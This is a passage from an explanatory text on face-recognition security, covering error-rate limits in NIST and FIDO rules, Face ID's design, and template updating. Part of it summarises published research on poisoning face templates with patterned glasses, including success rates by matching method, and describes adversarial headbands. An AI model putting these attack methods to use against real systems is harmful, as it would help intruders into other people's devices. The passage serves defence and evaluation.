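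Phones may be another exception. Raff and colleagues consider robust models especially useful in products that put the model in customers' hands, where an attacker can take it apart. Anyone who buys a phone gets its face recognition network, although secure hardware may make the network difficult to extract. Raff and colleagues also expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest form of attack if companies improve only their other defenses, and they recommend that companies plan for robustness in the long term.

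### Limits set by rule

Many owners don't choose freely, because a customer, regulator or certification scheme sets limits. The main limits come from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) and from *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. The next table gives their current figures. FIDO counts whole transactions, so its rates are not exactly comparable with NIST's.

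| Rule | Strangers accepted | Users rejected | Spoofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | At most 0.01% | Under 5% (recommended) | Under 7% (recommended) |
| FIDO, login devices, levels 1 and 2 | 1% | 7% | 15% at level 1, 7% at level 2 |
| FIDO, login devices, levels 1+ and 2+ | 0.01% | 5% | 15% at level 1+, 7% at level 2+ |
| FIDO, remote face checks, level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% of any one kind, 4% overall |
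| FIDO, remote face checks, level 2 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the document supplies a digital picture | 7% of any one kind, 4% overall |

FIDO's looser limits on accepting strangers partly reflect the size of its tests. Levels 1 and 2 require only 25 people, who form 300 pairs, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 0.01%, so the manufacturer has to support that figure with its own data. One passage in the document assigns the 0.01% limit to levels 2 and 2+ instead, but the table is probably right. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that the benchmarks were 1% and 7% when a fingerprint sensor from Elan Microelectronics passed at level 2. It also reports that FIDO requires a certified biometric component only for login devices at its third security level and above.

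The international standard for testing spoof detection, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), covers how to run and report the tests, but not the security of the whole system. NIST and FIDO refer to it for methods and add their own pass marks. A claim that a product was tested to this standard therefore means little without saying how many spoofs were accepted. The 2023 edition also introduced a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected users, as Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains. This measure makes it harder for a manufacturer to look secure by rejecting nearly everybody, but it doesn't account for how often attacks happen or what they cost.

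The limits are matters of judgment, and they have changed. NIST's limit on false matches used to be 1 in 1,000, and the tighter figure reflects better technology, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. A draft of the current guidelines would have let systems accept up to 15% of spoofs. FaceTec, which sells face verification software, asked for zero, and NIST settled on 7%. FIDO loosened its limit on rejected users from 3% in an early draft to 5% in 2020.

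Fixed limits have advantages. They don't require an estimate of how often attacks occur, an independent laboratory can check them, and they make products easier to compare. They also give manufacturers a reason to do better than the limit, since the FIDO Alliance observes that a product that only just meets it might fail the test by chance.

But NIST's limits don't show which of the example's two models would lose less money. If the laboratory's spoofs succeeded as often as the example's attacks, the tolerant model would meet all the limits, and the strict model would narrowly miss one because it rejects exactly 5% of users. Yet with 100 attacks a year, the tolerant model would lose $5,020 more than the strict one.

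A 7% limit also lets through more attacks than it may seem to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. NIST permits ten consecutive failed attempts if the system has adequate spoof detection. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each attempt, and it must disable face recognition after no more than 100 failures. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about half the time, and within 100 almost always. These are upper estimates, since a photograph that fails once will probably fail again, but they still give an owner a good reason to set a lower limit on attempts, which NIST allows.

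For injected images, FIDO's remote face certification requires the manufacturer to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documents. FIDO says future versions may include attempts to break in. Certification against spoofs covers the fourteen kinds the laboratory tries, so it offers little assurance about a headband designed to fool the system unless that is one of them.

### Who bears the rejections

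The expected loss adds up everyone's rejections, so it can fall while one group gains nothing. Suppose people in headscarves make 20,000 of the million attempts, and both models reject half of these. The strict model rejects 4.1% of everyone else's attempts and the tolerant one 1.0%, which gives the overall rates of 5% and 2%. Switching to the tolerant model saves other users about 30,000 rejections. Headscarf wearers are rejected as often as before, but strangers and attackers may find it easier to get into their phones too.

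One response is to assign a higher cost to repeated rejections. The tenth in a day is worse than the first, because by then the user has probably given up on face unlock. If each rejection of a headscarf wearer counted as $1 instead of $0.10, the group's 10,000 rejections would cost $10,000 a year. This is more than twice the cost of all other users' rejections under the strict model, so a developer using the formula would work on recognizing headscarf wearers first. The $1 weight is a moral judgment as much as an estimate, and the developer should state it openly.

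The alternative is to limit the rejection rate for each group, whatever the total loss. FIDO Alliance certification includes an optional test of this kind, which requires at least 245 people in total. The rejection rate must be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. This limit is above the usual 5% to allow for chance differences, since a group may contain only about 50 people. Headwear is not one of the required categories, but a manufacturer can agree with the laboratory and FIDO to add others.

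NIST's limit on false matches applies to every demographic group separately, while its recommended limit on false non-matches is a single overall figure. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports on tests that compared each algorithm's worst-served group with the average for all groups. For false non-matches, the worst group's rate was almost always less than twice the average. For false matches, it ranged from about six times the average to more than 300 times. If the average were 1 in 100,000, a group with six times that rate would meet NIST's limit, but a group with 300 times that rate would be at 30 times the limit.

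If an owner lowered the threshold just for headscarf wearers, so that the phone rejected them no more often than anyone else, their phones would also be easier for strangers and attackers to get into. NIST rules this out by requiring one fixed threshold for everybody, though owners must always offer a non-biometric alternative.

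## Accepting more users without accepting more attacks

Besides choosing how strict to make the model, a developer can change the system around it, for example by storing a second template, adding a sensor or asking for a passcode. Some of these changes help users more than attackers, and most don't require the noise examples or combined training described earlier. Apple's Face ID uses nearly all of these changes. *Facial matching security* lists hats and scarves among the things Face ID is designed to work with, so its developers have had to handle the headband problem in a real product.

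### A second appearance for one user

A Face ID user who sometimes looks very different, for example in heavy makeup, can enrol an alternate appearance. Apple's *If Face ID isn’t working on your iPhone or iPad Pro* also suggests this for some people whose glasses interfere with Face ID. The phone then has two templates, and the user has to match only one.

So does a stranger. If a random person matches one template with probability p, the chance of matching at least one of k unrelated templates is

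1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

or about kp when p is small. Apple's figures fit this formula. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance that a random person could unlock the phone is less than 1 in 1 million with one appearance and up to 1 in 500,000 with two. For fingerprints it rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000 with five fingers enrolled.

Unlike a lower threshold, a second enrolled appearance adds risk only for the people who need it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users always wear a headscarf outdoors and each enrols a second appearance. If this doubles the false match rate on their phones, the average rate across all the phones rises by 2%. If the developer instead lowered everyone's threshold until each phone's rate doubled, the average would rise by 100%.

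A second template can allow a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with cosine scores, a user wearing a headband scored 0.71 against a template enrolled bareheaded and 1.00 against one enrolled wearing that headband. With both templates stored, the developer could raise the threshold to 0.90 and still accept the user bareheaded or in the enrolled headband. However, the phone would reject the user in any other headband, and a stranger who borrowed the enrolled one would score 0.50 instead of zero.

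### More evidence from the uncovered face

The phone could also ignore the forehead whenever it detects a headband, and require a good match from the rest of the face. In the linear example, the rest of the face contributed 0.60 to the user's score. Suppose it contributes 0.38 to the stranger's. If the phone requires 0.50 from this part alone, it will accept the user in any headband, and no headband pattern will get the stranger in.

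The user's sibling is harder to keep out. The sibling scored 0.58 on the rest of the face and 0.02 on the forehead, so the ordinary rule, with its threshold of 0.70, rejects them. But the sibling can get in by putting on a plain headband, because the phone then switches to the headband rule, which accepts them. Any system with a special rule for covered faces lets the attacker choose between the rules.

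Apple's option for face masks has the same structure, with several restrictions on when the special rule applies. According to Apple's *Use Face ID while wearing a mask with iPhone 12 and later*, it analyzes the area around the eyes, and the user has to turn it on. It does not work with sunglasses and is available only for 6.5 hours after a successful face match, a passcode entry or an unlock through an Apple Watch or Vision Pro headset, so a thief who finds a phone that has lain unused overnight can't use it. But a successful match in a mask extends the period by 6.5 hours, so an attacker who gets in once can keep the option available.

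Apple gives the same limit of 1 in 1 million with the mask option on, but warns that masks add to the already higher risk of a false match for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. One would expect this from the sibling in the linear example. Apple's *Set up Face ID on iPhone* adds that Face ID is most accurate when set up for full-face recognition only.

### Removing the headband or typing a passcode

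Asking the user to take off the headband avoids the special rule. An attacker must also take theirs off, and so loses the pattern. Removing a headband takes most people a few seconds, but some headscarf wearers cannot comply in public. The phone also has to detect the headband. An attacker might print one that the software mistakes for skin and hair, and the phone might tell a user with a heavy fringe to remove a headband they aren't wearing.

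Requiring the passcode for every unusual input has similar drawbacks. Among the 1,000 users in the earlier example, 200 wore a headband for one unlock a day and 20 wore a headscarf for 50. The headband group would type the passcode 200 extra times a day in total and the headscarf group 1,000 times, so the smaller group would do most of the extra typing.

Attackers can also use the passcode to get in, and each time a user enters it in public, a thief has another chance to watch. Anyone who picks up an iPhone can force a passcode entry, because the phone requires the passcode after five failed face matches. Apple (2025) describes theft by someone who has also learned the passcode as much rarer than ordinary theft, but it built Stolen Device Protection to guard against it.

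When Stolen Device Protection is on and the phone is away from familiar places such as home and work, using saved passwords and credit cards requires a face or fingerprint, and the passcode is not accepted instead. Changing the passcode or adding a new face then requires two biometric checks an hour apart, according to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*. Without these checks, a thief with the passcode could enrol their own face and pass every later face check. The exception for familiar places leaves the phone less protected against housemates and colleagues, although users can switch the exception off. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reported that Apple was turning the feature on by default. App developers can also refuse the passcode as a substitute for a face or fingerprint, according to Apple's security guide of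 January 2026.

These protections make tolerance more valuable. The earlier calculation was based on a rejected user losing ten seconds typing a passcode. Without that option, a user rejected because of a headscarf may be unable to reach a saved password until they get home. An accepted impostor also gains more, because the face check now guards things the passcode alone can't open. The developer should therefore weigh the harm from false rejections and false acceptances separately for each action.

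### Depth, infrared and liveness checks

Extra sensors can separate a headband's pattern from the shape of the face behind it. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes how Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map and also takes an infrared image. A flat photograph doesn't have the depth of a face. A printed pattern barely changes the shape of a headband, and colors that contrast strongly in ordinary light may look alike in infrared. An attacker would have to find materials that make the pattern visible in infrared, or build a three-dimensional object.

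Apple also uses a neural network trained to resist spoofs and a check that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone. The attention check makes it harder to unlock the phone of someone who is asleep. Blind users can turn it off, and Apple disables it when the VoiceOver screen reader is on, but those users then lose its protection. Apple always requires the check when someone unlocks the phone while wearing a mask.

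Suppose a headband designed to fool the matcher succeeds 16% of the time, and an added spoof detector misses 10% of such headbands. If the two failures were independent, the attack would succeed 1.6% of the time. If the matcher rejects 5% of users and the detector wrongly rejects 1%, about 6% of users would be rejected by at least one of them. That would be a good tradeoff, but an attacker can design one object to fool both, so the failures are far from independent.

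Recent evidence gives little reason to rely on a detector just because a system has one. Fitzsimmons and Czajka's liveness detectors accepted faces shown on a laptop screen, and the survey *Face De-Identification* described worn objects that got past commercial services. Neither result shows how Face ID would perform, and Apple's account describes its design but doesn't give attack success rates.

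Digital injection needs a different defense because the attacker bypasses the lens. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the Face ID camera digitally signs its data, randomizes the order of images and depth maps, and projects a device-specific pattern. This should make it hard to substitute a recording between the camera and the matcher. But the signature only shows which camera produced the data, so it doesn't stop someone from holding a good enough spoof in front of the lens.

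A remote identity service often can't count on an applicant's phone having a signed camera. If the service accepts ordinary uploads from applicants without the right hardware, attackers can claim to lack it too. A fallback that omits the injection controls in NIST's guidelines would undo much of the benefit of those controls.

New sensors also cause new rejections. Some sunglasses block infrared light. Apple advises users who have trouble with the new camera on the iPhone 18 Pro to remove privacy screen protectors and heavy makeup, avoid strong backlight, and, if they wear both glasses and a mask in low light, take off the glasses or adjust the mask.

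### Limiting what a weaker check can open

Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo, lacks the hardware for Face ID. In November 2026, Apple added a simpler face unlock to a test version of the phone's software. This feature uses the ordinary front camera. Apple put the feature's accuracy at about 1 in 50,000 and said it lacks Face ID's protections, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in *„Entsperren per Gesicht“ ungleich Face ID* (2026).

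Apple compensates by restricting what a face match can do. According to reports collected in *iOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), a match unlocks the phone but cannot authorize payments or open saved passwords, and the user needs a fingerprint or passcode after 45 minutes of inactivity. On Google's Pixel phones, by contrast, face unlock also works for purchases and logins (Simons, 2026, *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo*).

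The restriction reduces the harm from a wrongful entry without changing the recognition model. It can also deter attacks. In the earlier game, entry was worth $1,500 to an attacker, and an attempt against the tolerant model was worth $90. If the restriction cut the value of entry to $300, an attempt would be worth $18, which is less than even the best-equipped attackers must spend. But messages and email on an unlocked phone might still be worth much more than $300 to some thieves.

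### Limiting the number of tries

If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, as assumed earlier, Face ID's limit of five failed matches would hold an attacker's overall chance to about 30%, compared with about 50% for ten tries. But a headband that fails once will probably fail again, so the limit matters most against attackers who can bring several different objects or adjust one after each failure.

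The limit is only a minor inconvenience for users if they can type a passcode instead. How well it protects them depends on when the count of failed attempts resets. If every successful unlock resets it, a housemate could make four attempts each evening, because the owner's normal use of the phone would clear the count. A developer could prevent this by also counting failures over a week, but users in headbands would then reach the limit more often.

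### When the template changes

People grow beards and get older, so a template that never changes gradually becomes a worse match. Apple describes two ways in which Face ID updates its stored data:

- After a successful match, it may keep the new embedding, if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches.
- After a near miss, if the user immediately enters the correct passcode, it captures the face again and adds the new embedding to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a limited number of matches, or if the user stops matching it.

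The second rule could help a user in a headband. If the phone narrowly rejects them and they type the passcode, it may recognize them in the headband next time. As described, the rule would also apply to a sibling who narrowly fails the face check and then types the passcode. A leaked passcode could therefore weaken the face check itself, at least for a while.

Updating the template also changes the acceptance region. The phone starts accepting some inputs and may stop accepting others, even though the network and threshold are the same. A laboratory that tests newly enrolled phones measures only the acceptance region before any updates.

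Storing one new embedding can extend the accepted region far enough to admit a stranger. A cosine threshold of 0.71 accepts every embedding within 45 degrees of a stored one, and most strangers' embeddings lie about 90 degrees from the user's. Suppose the phone accepts and stores an embedding 45 degrees from the user's, in the direction of a particular stranger. The region now reaches 90 degrees in that direction, and the stranger gets in with a bare face.

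The developer can prevent this by storing only embeddings close to the original enrolment. If new ones must lie within 20 degrees of it, the region can't extend beyond 65 degrees, however many updates there are. But users whose appearance really does change by more than that will have to enrol again.

### Turning one break-in into lasting access

An attacker can exploit updating. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic studied an attacker who wears patterned glasses that make their face resemble the user's just enough for the system to accept it. The system stores the disguised face as a new sample of the user. The attacker then returns with glasses that disguise them less, and each accepted sample moves the boundary closer to the attacker's own face, until the system accepts them without glasses. Security researchers call this *poisoning*, because the attacker corrupts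 the data on which later decisions depend.

The first pair of glasses has to fool the system, so the attacker gets in before any poisoning takes place. Updating then makes the access permanent and removes the need for a disguise. The user is unlikely to notice, because in the experiments the system kept accepting the user and rejecting other strangers almost as before.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three face networks. They enrolled each victim with ten pictures and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The attacker had one photograph of the victim and knew the network, but not the stored template. The table gives the range of success rates across the networks for three ways of comparing a new picture with the stored ones.

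| Comparison with | After 1 added sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| The nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| A boundary fitted to the stored samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Comparing with the nearest sample was the riskiest method because a single bad sample is enough to let similar ones in. An average changes more slowly, but when the researchers gave recent samples more weight, as a developer might to keep up with a changing face, the success rate of attacks on average-based systems after three injected samples rose from 9–20% to 55–86%. Across all variants, attackers who knew the network succeeded in more than 70% of cases within ten injections.

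Attackers who designed the glasses on a different network succeeded in about 15% of cases. Most failures happened at the start, when the system did not accept the glasses. The 15% figure may somewhat overstate the attackers' success, because they could use the system under attack to tune their guesses about which samples would pass.

The results do not apply directly to Face ID. The researchers drew the glasses digitally on ordinary photographs, with no depth sensor or liveness check. Their thresholds produced equal error rates of 0.9% to 3%, far higher than Face ID's 1 in 1 million. Their systems also kept every accepted sample forever, whereas Apple discards the samples it adds. Discarding added samples may be a simple precaution for any developer, since an attacker would have to keep returning to replace them.

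Lovisotto and colleagues also built a detector. Poisoned samples all pull the template toward the attacker, so the detector measures the angle between successive changes to the template and raises an alarm if it is too small. It caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the systems still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

The detector's equal error rate on individual pairs of updates was between about 7% and 14%, depending on what was changing in the user's appearance. Ordinary glasses, especially sunglasses, were the hardest case because they also shift the embedding in a consistent direction. Someone who starts wearing a headband every day might set off the same alarm. At a false alarm rate of 14%, a phone that compared one pair of updates a day would raise a false alarm about once a week. This would be tolerable if the phone only asked for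 a passcode before storing the sample, but not if it locked the user out. The detector was also not tested against attacks designed to evade it, for instance by approaching the user's template along a less direct path.

### What to monitor after release

A developer can learn much from simple counts without collecting face data. Apple says that Face ID data never leaves the device, but a phone could, with the user's consent, report how often someone enters the correct passcode immediately after a rejection. Most of these people are probably legitimate users, so the count roughly measures false non-matches. Other useful counts are lockouts, template updates, spoof-detector alarms and uses of each special rule, such as the one for masks.

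Successful attacks are much harder to detect, because the phone records them as ordinary unlocks. If a software update made the phone accept looser matches, rejections would fall and the developer's data would show an improvement even if more attacks were succeeding. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside the phone, including fraud claims, police reports, published research and regular attempts by its own testers to break in.

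It helps to set the alarm levels before release. Suppose the phone normally rejects 5% of headscarf wearers' attempts, and each week the developer samples one attempt from each of 1,000 wearers. About 50 rejections are normal, and chance alone will push the number above 64 only about once a year, so a higher count should prompt an investigation. For attacks, the developer can start from the break-even point in the cost comparison, which was 37 attacks a year. If only about a third of attacks are discovered, 12 known cases in a year would be enough to reconsider the choice between the strict and tolerant models.

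Some changes should trigger new tests even if every count looks normal:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new network or threshold | All error rates, and attacks designed for the new network |
| A new camera or sensor | Rejections for every listed variation, and spoof tests |
| A new rule for updating templates | Tests with strangers and attackers on templates that have been in use for months |
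| A new use, such as payments | The list of attackers and the cost comparison |
| A change to the passcode fallback | Rejections of users who would have no other way in |
| A published attack on a similar system | That attack, adapted to this system |

Jadhav (2026) reports in *Apple adds supplemental image processing to iPhone 18 Pro Face ID* that the iPhone 18 Pro added another source of image data to Face ID's matching process. A change like this can alter both which users the phone rejects and which objects fool it, so test results from the previous model may not apply to the new one.

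Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Says Software Fix for iPhone 18 Pro Face ID Reboots* that the same phones also froze or restarted after failed Face ID attempts. Apple promised a software fix within days. A test that recorded only whether the phone accepted or rejected each face could have missed this fault. An iPhone requires its passcode after a restart, so the restarts also made users enter a passcode that a thief could watch them type.
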